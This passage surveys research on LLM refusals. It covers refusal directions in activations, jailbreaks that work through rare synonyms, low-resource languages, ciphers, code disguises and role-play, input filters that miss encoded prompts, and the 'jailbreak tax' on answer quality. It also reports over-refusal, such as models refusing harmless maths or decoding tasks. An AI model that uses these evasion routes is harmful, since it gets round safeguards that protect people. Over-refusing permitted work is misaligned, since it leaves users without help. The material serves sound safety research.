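Xue and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell as the requests became less similar to the training data. The level 1 result is at least as relevant to uncommon wording. Changing the words while keeping the content lowered refusals by less than one percentage point, so refusal training did carry over to ordinary paraphrases. The large fall came at level 3, where the content had changed as well, so wording alone can't explain it. For Llama 2, part of the fall was also there before the training, because the model already refused level 3 requests less often than the original triggers. Training raised refusals by about 45 percentage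 points for the original triggers and 29 for level 3.

"Secondary balance units" is also a paraphrase that keeps the content, yet two of the three Janus-Pro models never refused it. The results may differ because Llama already treats GPT-4o's common synonyms as near-equivalents, whereas Janus-Pro's rare expression appeared only in the first training stage. Consistent with this explanation, Xue and colleagues found that the ordinary chat questions the trained model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This is a correlation, but it suggests that refusals spread to whatever the model represents as similar, even if a person would not consider it similar.

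Refusal training normally includes harmless examples to teach a model what it should answer, often from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. As a possible remedy, the researchers tested 248 harmless examples made from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. After training with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 57% of everyday questions. With the trigger examples, those rates were 1% and 21%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

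A model that refuses 96% of maths problems will probably refuse most rare expressions too, even if it has learned nothing about them. A high refusal rate for uncommon wording therefore means little unless the same model answers harmless requests in similar wording. Xue and colleagues did not test rare wordings of harmful requests. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify partial answers.

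### The effect of a stock refusal sentence

The wording of refusals also affects what a model learns. Refusal examples usually open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They took four models that had only been pretrained and trained each on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the form of the refusals.

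They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. Each column gives results for two test sets.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
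| Stock sentence only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% and 46% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusal sentences, then reason | 55% and 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the stock sentence let the model answer many more harmless questions but made it slightly less safe. The "thank you" row is the most revealing because the phrase doesn't express refusal, yet it did nearly as much damage as an apology. Any fixed opening seems to give the model a shortcut, because it can learn to produce the opening whenever a request looks risky, and the rest of the refusal follows.

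Another experiment tested whether such a shortcut can attach to a single word. Kim and Kim chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each of five versions of the training data, only the roughly 51 requests containing one of the words received a stock refusal sentence. The other refusals only gave a reason. Kim and Kim then asked each resulting model 50 harmless questions about each word.

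Compared with a model trained on reasons alone, each model answered fewer questions about the word it was trained on. The falls were 10 percentage points for "drug", 6 for "kill", 24 for "money", 12 for "steal" and 16 for "shoot". However, the four models trained on other words also answered 18 points fewer "money" questions, so only 6 points of that fall are specific to the word. With 50 questions per word, 6 points is only three questions. The evidence is clearest for "shoot", where the other models showed no fall.

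Kim and Kim also examined how much each part of a question affected the start of the reply, and classified the influential parts by hand for 153 harmless questions. In the model trained with a stock sentence and a reason, the influence came from meaningful content in only 17 cases, from an isolated risky word in 88, and from something uninformative in 48. In the model trained on reasons alone, it came from meaningful content in 150 cases.

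If refusals attach partly to particular words, replacing those words with a rare expression removes part of what prompts a refusal. That would help explain the refusal gap in the feet study. But a model trained on reasons alone should then also resist jailbreaks better, and it hardly did. Across four benchmarks of harmful and jailbreak-style requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training with the stock sentence as well. Mistral-7B answered 15% and 16%. Either reliance on risky words is a minor cause of jailbreaks, or these benchmarks contain too few prompts that avoid such words. Testing rare synonyms would be the direct way to find out, but Kim and Kim did not do this.

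### Measuring refusal inside the model

We can't tell why a model answered a request from its behaviour alone, so a more direct approach is to measure its activations. Each layer produces thousands of activations for each token, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The refusal direction is the direction in this space that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

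Researchers usually estimate it as a difference of means. Let h(x) be the activations for request x at a chosen layer and token. Let m₁ be the average of h(x) over requests the model refuses, and m₀ the average over requests it answers. The refusal direction is:

**r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖**

The double bars stand for length, so dividing by ‖m₁ − m₀‖ gives r a length of 1. A request's refusal score is the dot product h(x) · r, which measures how far its activations lie along r.

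As an example, suppose that a model has only two activations per token, and that we have recorded four requests.

| Request | Activations | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Refused | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Answered | (1, −3) | −1.8 |
| Answered | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

The averages are m₁ = (5, 2) and m₀ = (2, −2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The first request scores 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2. The refused requests average 4.6 and the answered ones −0.4, so a simple rule is to predict a refusal for any score above the midpoint, 2.1.

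*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits the refusal direction to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who also found that changing a model's activations along this direction changed whether the model refused. The direction therefore plays some part in causing refusals.

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. A model refuses most of the first group and answers most of the second, so this comparison can confuse whether the model represents a request as harmful with whether it is about to refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by estimating a direction for each. It estimates the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered.

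The distinction matters because a rare expression could get past refusals in two ways. Suppose that in the example above the harmfulness direction is (1, 0), so that the harmfulness score is simply the first activation. The refused requests average 5 on it and the answered ones 2, with a midpoint of 3.5. Now take two rare wordings of the same harmful request:

- The first has activations (2, −1). Its harmfulness score is 2 and its refusal score is 0.4, both below their midpoints. The model has not registered the harm.
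- The second has activations (5, −2). Its harmfulness score is 5, as high as that of an average refused request, but its refusal score is only 1.4. The model has registered the harm without this leading to a refusal.

The model answers in both cases, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that the first calls for more or better safety data, while the second calls for repairing the connection between registering harm and refusing. Modal aphasia would predict the first pattern in the feet study. Measuring the harmfulness score of "secondary balance units" in the three Janus-Pro models could test that.

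### Whether models register harm separately from refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. A chat program adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message, so they recorded activations at the last token of the message and at the last token of the whole prompt. They were most interested in harmful requests the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

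At the end of the message, the harmful requests that the models answered resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled other answered requests. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The models seemed to detect harmfulness before determining whether to refuse, and the response did not always match what they had detected.

To test causation, the researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on the researchers' post about the paper objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the test might undermine the claim that the refusal direction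 produces refusals. One of the researchers replied that the direction may be shallow and mainly prompt the words that models use to refuse. If so, harmfulness and refusal would still be separate, but the name "refusal direction" would overstate what the direction does.

Later measurements mostly support a separation, though not a complete one. A common measure is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.6 in the worked example. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late ones, so whether they look separate depends on the layer measured. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which covers jailbreaks spread over several messages, calls the two "partially distinct". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports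 that in a multilingual model the harm signal was similar across languages, but refusals were uneven.

Rodríguez and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that a model can detect harm without refusing. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setup where the model could act through software tools. With tools, refusal rates fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat and 10% with tools. The requests' harmfulness was easy to read from the activations in both settings, but with tools a request had to score considerably higher on harmfulness before the model refused it.

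*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar separation between harm and refusal in diffusion language models, which fill in all parts of a reply over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's activations for the reply while it was still empty. The classifier's median score, out of 1, was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model then answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that the model then refused. If the classifier had detected only a coming refusal, these scores would have been reversed. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the researchers do not claim that the signal is purely about harm.

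The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that the directions in a model's activations used to score harmfulness can pick up superficial features of the wording. This makes them look more accurate than they are when the test prompts resemble the ones used to find them. The post also reports that different kinds of harm do not share a single direction. One way to check for reliance on wording is to test harmful and harmless prompts with matching vocabulary. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports such a test on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model with an unusual architecture. A detector that used only surface wording ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 54% of the time, close to chance. One that used the model's activations did so 95% of the time, so the activations carry more information than the presence of risky words.

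That test shows that a harmfulness measure need not score harmless uses of risky words as harmful. It does not show that the measure can detect harmful requests that contain no risky words, such as those phrased in rare expressions. Researchers estimate the direction from plainly worded prompts, so it could miss the same requests that refusal training misses. A low score for a rare expression might mean that the model did not represent the request as harmful, or that it did and the measure failed to detect this.

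Subject to that caution, the most relevant comparison of jailbreaks comes from Chua and colleagues, who measured three kinds of successful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play prompts scored high on harmfulness but low on refusal. Prompts that another model had rewritten to sound innocent scored low on harmfulness but, oddly, high on refusal. The model still answered them, so a high refusal score does not guarantee a refusal. Requests disguised as code scored low on both and looked much like harmless prompts.

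The code disguise is the closest of these to an encoding, and its scores are consistent with the model failing to detect the harm when it reads the prompt. The scores changed over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The role-play and rewritten prompts now produced activations much like those of ordinary harmful answers, for both harmfulness and refusal. Scores for the code-disguised requests moved away from those of harmless requests but were only moderate. A model may therefore miss the harm in a request and detect it only in its own plain-language answer, after it has started to comply.

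It is not yet known whether this holds for encodings in general. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tried to measure what models register when they read encoded prompts. A standard statistical test suggested that the measure worked for 14 encodings, but only two passed a comparison with text that could not be decoded at all. The paper withdrew its attempt to explain the refusals and reported only how the models behaved.

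## Benchmarks: how often models refuse uncommon wording, and how good the answers are

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts that researchers can give to many models. To measure the effect of uncommon wording, they use a matched-pair design, writing each restricted request once in plain wording and once in uncommon wording, then sending both versions to the same model. If the two versions have the same meaning, any difference between the replies comes from the wording.

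Replies to uncommon wording also fall into Wei and colleagues' three classes of refusals, on-topic answers, and failures to understand. Many benchmarks record only two outcomes, so the difference they report in refusal rates between common and uncommon wording depends on how they score failures to understand.

### Why failures to understand need their own score

Suppose researchers give a model 100 restricted requests in plain English and in two little-used languages, A and B. The numbers are invented.

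| Outcome | Plain English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Answered on topic | 9 | 10 | 68 |
| Not understood | 1 | 60 | 2 |

The model answers 9 requests in English, 10 in language A and 68 in language B, so it is hardly more dangerous in A than in English. The refusal gap for each language depends on the scoring rule.

| Treatment of failures to understand | Refusal gap for A | Refusal gap for B |
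|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | 1 point | 59 points |
| Count them as successful jailbreaks | 60 points | 60 points |
| Leave them out | 16 points | 60 points |

Counting failures as refusals makes A look as safe as English. That is roughly true for this model, but it refuses 75% of the 40 requests in A that it understands, compared with 91% in English, so a successor that reads A better might answer many more. Counting failures as successful jailbreaks instead overstates A's risk, because it gives A and B the same gap even though the model answers nearly seven times as many requests in B.

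The best estimate of r, the refusal rate for requests the model has understood, excludes requests the model failed to understand. The present danger depends on the share of all requests that the model answers, u(1 − r), which for A is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Readers can calculate both figures if a benchmark reports all three outcomes.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language gave the replies separate marks for whether they showed understanding, engaged with the request, and were harmful.

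Refusal rates ran as high as 69% in English and as low as 0% in Yoruba. Most of the models understood little of the Yoruba, so they gave fewer harmful replies than the low refusal rates would suggest. Aya 101, which its developer trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. The success rate for attacks on GPT-4o mini, however, was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. These rates aren't comparable with those from tests about weapons or crime, because the annotators also counted ethnic stereotypes as harmful, even flattering ones.

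Refusal rates can also overstate a model's safety. In the Hausa study *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), every version of the model reached a high refusal rate almost at once, including one with no safety tuning. That version looked safe because it could not write fluent Hausa.

A model that can't handle harmless requests in a language probably can't read harmful ones in it either, so testing harmless requests is an easy way to check comprehension. *AfriGuard* (2026), a benchmark for ten African languages, includes both safe and unsafe prompts.

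### Translated requests to small open models

*Minionese* uses 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common English test set, and pairs each with a harmless request of the same structure. The full set has 55,440 prompts across all languages and kinds of change. The paper tests them on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

With plain translation, the success rate on Llama was about 8% for the languages with the most training data (Tier 1) and more than 70% for those in Tiers 3 and 4. It reached 100% for Yoruba, 98% for Scottish Gaelic and 97% for Zulu. The Tier 4 averages were close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Translationese often worked better than plain translation, raising the rate for Hindi on Llama from 15% to 48%.

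These rates probably overstate the danger. The researchers removed replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, translated the rest back into English, and counted each one as a jailbreak unless an automatic classifier labeled it a refusal. They did not check whether a reply addressed the request, so a fluent answer to a misread question counted as a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of Anyanwu and colleagues' six models, most of which understood Yoruba poorly.

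The results for transliteration are the hardest to interpret. On Llama, the success rate was 99% for Korean in Latin letters and 97% for Chinese. Without tone marks, Chinese in Latin letters is highly ambiguous, so the model may often have answered a different question. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so transliteration should hardly change them. Yet on Qwen, the success rate fell from 75% under plain translation to 0% for Yoruba, and from 90% to 0% for Scottish Gaelic. The paper attributes this to stronger refusal, but a fault in preparing or scoring the prompts seems at least as likely.

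Code-switching gives more convincing evidence because much of the request stays in English, so the model is less likely to misread it. The success rate for requests that mixed English with Yoruba was 82% on Llama and 62% on Aya. For Zulu, it was 85% and 62%. The success rate for code-switching also varied least between tiers, so a provider can't assume that only the smallest languages matter.

For *Minionese*, researchers also trained a probe on the models' activations in each language to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its score was how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. The score was at least 85% for languages in Tiers 1 to 3, even those in which the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the later layers.

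The researchers infer two kinds of failure. In Tier 3, the models detect harm, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to cause a refusal. In the lowest-resource languages, the models do not detect the harm, though a model that could not process the language at all would show the same pattern. The evidence for the first kind is weakened because each harmful prompt differs from its harmless partner in only a few words, so a probe could learn to recognise those words without detecting harm more generally.

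Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the refusal signal more directly in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, each with a literal translation and a version that native speakers rewrote to sound natural locally. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen with seven or eight billion parameters.

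Let e be a model's average activations for harmful English prompts minus its average for harmless ones, and let t be the same difference in another language. The measure is:

**retained share = (e · t) / (e · e)**

The ratio of e · t to e · e is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language move the activations as far along the English direction as English ones do. For Swahili on Llama, e · t was 4.7 and e · e was 17.3, which gives 27%. This was by far the highest result. Almost all the others were below 10%, and several were negative.

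Rewriting the requests in local terms changed little. The literal and local versions moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, partly because both directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for local ones. This probability doesn't measure how often models refuse, because a model can refuse in other words or switch to another language.

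Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful ideas without connecting them to refusal. But the study's native speakers reported a simpler problem: the models often did not understand the prompts. Replies in Twi copied the prompt or inserted Bible verses, and replies in Amharic were in broken script. One Mistral reply in Swahili was coherent and complied with a harmful request, so a model can understand such a request and not refuse it, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

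### Commercial models

The models in both studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 requests in each of four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the matching English requests, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. The gaps from English run from 35 to 55 percentage points. The paper also defines "refusal centroid drift" as one minus the ratio of a language's refusal rate to the English rate. For Igala that would be 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the gap between the two rates.

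The pairs are poorly matched because the English requests were blunt, whereas those in the other languages were framed as folklore, history or role-play. Such framing can weaken refusals in any language, so the gap combines the effects of language and framing. Faruna considers language the main effect but gives no refusal rates for the same framings in English.

The scoring program looked for English refusal phrases and treated any reply under 20 words as a likely refusal, so it could count a refusal written in Igala as an answer, or a short, confused reply as a refusal. With only 14 requests, each reply changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. If the model refused 5 of 14 in Igala, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 65%. The drop in refusals from English is too large to be chance, but the order of the four languages could be due to chance.

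*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) is a larger and better-matched comparison, which tested six models on the same requests in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard set, with no jailbreak other than the change of language.

| Model | English | Highest rate in another language |
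|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 6% (Swahili) |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% (Bengali) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2% | 39.5% (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 47.5% (Telugu) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 49.5% (Telugu) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 54% (Bengali) |

The two commercial models hardly changed between languages. GPT-4o gave 8 unsafe replies in English and 16 in Bengali, and Sonnet 4 was no safer in English than in the other languages. All four open models became much less safe in at least one language. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B did almost as badly as the 8B version. Bengali, Telugu and Swahili have far more text online than Igala, so commercial models could still be much less safe in languages like Igala.

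GPT-4o sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. Native speakers checked 100 replies in each language except Swahili, with agreement scores of 0.70 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Invalid replies must have stayed in the HarmBench totals, although Atil and colleagues say they set them aside, because every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, or one request in 200. Including invalid replies lowers the unsafe rate just as refusals do, so the open models may be less safe on requests they understand than the table suggests.

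Adding a conventional jailbreak reversed the pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain requests got unsafe replies 6% of the time in English and 50% in Telugu. With the stronger of two jailbreak methods, the rates were 94.5% in English and 60% in Telugu. A likely reason is that the jailbreak removed most refusals in both languages, so the result depended on how well the model could follow a complicated prompt. It probably did this better in English.

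None of these benchmarks covers a leading model from late 2026. A newer model may refuse more reliably in small languages, but it will probably also understand them better, so the older results do not show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

### Encoded text, with separate scores for requests and answers

An encoded text has exactly one correct decoding, so understanding is easier to score than with a translation. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) used this in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* to separate two kinds of safety. They asked five models from 2024 to decode harmless passages, harmful requests, and the openings of harmful answers. Scores on the harmless passages measure whether a model can read the encoding. A lower score on harmful requests suggests that the model is refusing them, and a lower score on harmful answers suggests that it avoids producing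 unsafe text.

The table gives the percentage of texts that each model decoded exactly, averaged over the four easiest encodings.

| Model | Harmless passages | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro could barely decode the encodings, so their scores don't measure safety. They would have ranked as the safest of the five on a benchmark that counted only harmful outputs. The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is clearest in Morse code, which both decoded well. Claude decoded 95% of harmless passages and 61% of harmful requests, while GPT-4o decoded 86% of each.

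Maskey and colleagues treat Claude's lower score on harmful requests as over-refusal, because decoding a dangerous question does not answer it. Producing a harmful answer is the more serious failure, and Claude held back less there. The exact-match scores also exaggerate both effects, because one wrong word counts the same as a refusal. On one cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% for harmless passages to 58% for harmful requests, but a measure of partial overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, because Claude had decoded most of the request in many of the cases without an exact match.

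The researchers also added the open filter Llama Guard to GPT-4o. GPT-4o still decoded 41% of harmful requests when the filter checked the encoded input, but only 5% when it checked the decoded output. Checking the output did not make GPT-4o worse at decoding harmless passages. Llama Guard could not read the code, but it could read the output because GPT-4o had already turned the code into plain English.

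### How much ability survives a jailbreak

An on-topic answer may still be wrong. Grading real weapon instructions requires experts, and without an unrestricted copy of the model, researchers can't tell how good its answer could have been. They therefore mostly use harmless questions with known answers and measure how much a jailbreak lowers the model's score.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports Claude Opus 4's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% on the plain questions. Under two disguises that broke up the request and altered the form of the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 4 therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and 49% under the second.

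These questions were harmless, so the test measures how much the disguise worsens the answers of a model that is willing to respond. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a refusal for the jailbreak to overcome.

1. They took biology and maths questions and recorded how many an unrestricted model answered correctly.
2. They made models refuse those questions, either by an instruction or by further training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they instead reworded maths problems to mention harmful subjects, which triggered its existing refusals.
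3. They applied eight jailbreak methods and checked the answers that came back.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

**tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before**

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions the model did not refuse, which keeps answer quality separate from the success rate. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly. A tax of 91%, the worst on that set, would reduce this to about 8%.

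The loss in answer quality varied widely between methods of getting past refusals. Further training to undo the refusals and filling the prompt with examples of compliance both caused almost no loss. Methods in which another model rewrites the request caused the largest losses, up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. A method's success rate did not predict how much it reduced answer quality, so a benchmark of refusals can't replace a test of quality.

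One of the eight methods was translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest maths problems, it reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by more than 40%. The translation benchmarks may therefore be poor measures of harm, because a model that understands the request and agrees to help may still reason worse in the other language.

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find this pattern in newer models, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost 7.7%.

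The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Most of the jailbreaks in the later one were ciphers, and a stronger model can decode ciphers that a weaker one can't. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that accuracy closely followed success at decoding. In the earlier study, the methods that reduced answer quality most had another model rewrite the prompt, and if the rewriting lost or confused part of the question, a larger model could not recover it. The later study also used harmless questions without making the models refuse them first, so it did not test how much overcoming a refusal worsens the answers.

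The later result is the better guide to current models, and it is less reassuring than the Opus 4 figures. The attack that was best at getting past Anthropic's filters, an automated search for text to place before the question, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, they were 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests biological knowledge. In a preliminary trial of a longer biology task with a version of Opus 4.6, the average loss was 40%. A disguise may therefore lower the quality of answers only slightly for a single fact, but considerably over the long projects that concern Anthropic most.

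### Whether a familiar term costs less than an encoding

A model given an encoded prompt must decode the words before it can think about the question, and some jailbreaks also require it to encode the answer. A rare synonym that the model knows needs no decoding, adds little or nothing to the length of the prompt, and lets the model reply in ordinary language, so it should lower the quality of the answer less than an encoding does.

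Zhu and colleagues' data support this indirectly. Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69), and this held separately for ciphers and for other methods. A one-word substitution would be at the low end of the range of added tokens. But none of their 28 jailbreaks, and none of Nikolić and colleagues' eight, was a plain rare synonym, so neither study measured how much accuracy is lost by using a known term.

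The closest thing to a measurement is a control in *The Jailbreak Tax*. To check that rewording had not spoiled the maths problems, the researchers made a version about unicorns, potions and other fanciful things. Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.1% on the original problems and 52.0% on this version. Such a large drop is surprising, because the words were familiar and the arithmetic was supposed to be the same. But GPT-4o did the rewording and may have broken many of the problems, so the result is poor evidence about vocabulary. A test of rare synonyms would need people to check that each question still has the same answer.

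A rare term could also make answers worse in a way that an encoding does not. Once a model has decoded a message, it is working with common words that it knows well, but it may poorly understand a word it has seldom seen. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) studied this using 27 compressed versions of open models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on ordinary hardware. The study asked every version to write sentences containing each of 429 rare English words and, separately, to define each word.

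Under the heaviest compression, models with fewer than two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. Their ability to use the words in sentences usually fell much less. Before compression, one such model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, its answer was that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet it still generated the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Performance fell more on rare words than on common ones, and generally fell most on the rarest.

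Models above about three billion parameters mostly kept their definitions. Qwen2.5 lost 66.6% of them at 1.5 billion parameters but only 3.6% at 7 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, so this damage probably does not affect them. The experiment is also about knowledge that a model had and then lost, which may differ from knowledge it never fully acquired.

Even so, it shows that a model can use a word fluently and still get its meaning wrong. A judge who sees a restricted term used confidently in a well-formed answer could therefore score nonsense as a successful jailbreak. Researchers could test for this without dangerous material by replacing one term in each of a set of science questions with a rare synonym, asking the model to define the synonym, and comparing its accuracy on the two versions. If accuracy fell only where the definition was wrong, the drop would come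 from poor understanding of the word. If it fell even where the definition was right, unfamiliar wording would itself reduce accuracy.

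## Records of real use: coded language on platforms and in prompts to AI

Researchers chose the wordings in all of those benchmarks. To learn what people do outside experiments, we need records such as chat messages, public reviews, prompt logs, news reports and the lists of coded terms that child-protection bodies keep.

### Coded language between people

Roblox is an online gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. It filters chat automatically and replaces blocked text with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded 336 hours of public chat from four popular games in 2024 and 2025. They used software to read the text off the screen, which gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked about 4% of the messages, in part or in full.

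To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each of whom had text masked by the filter at least seven times. These users treated the masking as feedback, splitting blocked text over several lines, respelling it, swapping letters for symbols, or trying one variant after another. Splitting was the most common method. Some users used code words, meaning abbreviations and substitutes that a reader has to interpret from context. Every code word the researchers noticed stood for a swear word or an insult.

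This is weak evidence that players use code words only for swearing. The sample included only players whom the filter had caught repeatedly, so it may have missed players whose code words always worked. Kaushik and colleagues also warn that they may not have recognised some of the younger players' slang.

In public reviews, some Chinese-speaking customers of American businesses write complaints that outsiders can't read, even with translation software. One example is the English phrase "newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat".

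Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, first read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants on Google Maps and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%). To find more, they searched a larger collection for coded expressions they already knew, added any new ones to the search list, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. The resulting dataset, CodedLang, has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language. They acknowledge that the search could miss expressions absent from their starting lists. An AI provider looking for coded language in prompts has much the same problem.

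The writers on both platforms were addressing other people, but a model may still learn their expressions. It is more likely to learn them from reviews, which stay on public pages, than from Roblox chat, which soon disappears from the screen and has no official collection tool for outsiders.

### How well models decode it

Wan and colleagues gave five models a definition and some examples of coded language, then asked whether each review contained coded language. Recall is the share of coded reviews that a model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged reviews that were coded.

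| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 68% |

DeepSeek had the best balance, but it would do much worse as a filter on ordinary reviews. Coded reviews make up 12% of CodedLang but only 0.35% of the unselected restaurant reviews. If the test covered the whole dataset, DeepSeek wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At the same rates, it would flag about 280 of 100,000 ordinary reviews correctly and about 3,100 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. The real result might be better, since some of the uncoded reviews in CodedLang were included only because they resembled coded ones.

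DeepSeek was also better at naming some types of coding than others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 for cipher-like nonsense and 0.47 for ordinary phrases that sound like something else. Only 47 reviews contained ciphers, but the result fits the earlier point that a code word made from everyday vocabulary is harder to filter than a string that looks odd.

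A model can flag a phrase as coded without understanding it, so the researchers also asked the models to predict each review's star rating. The average squared difference between GPT-5 mini's predictions and the actual ratings was 0.52 on uncoded reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. The error on coded reviews fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the coded expressions with their plain meanings, so most of the extra error came from the coded wording.

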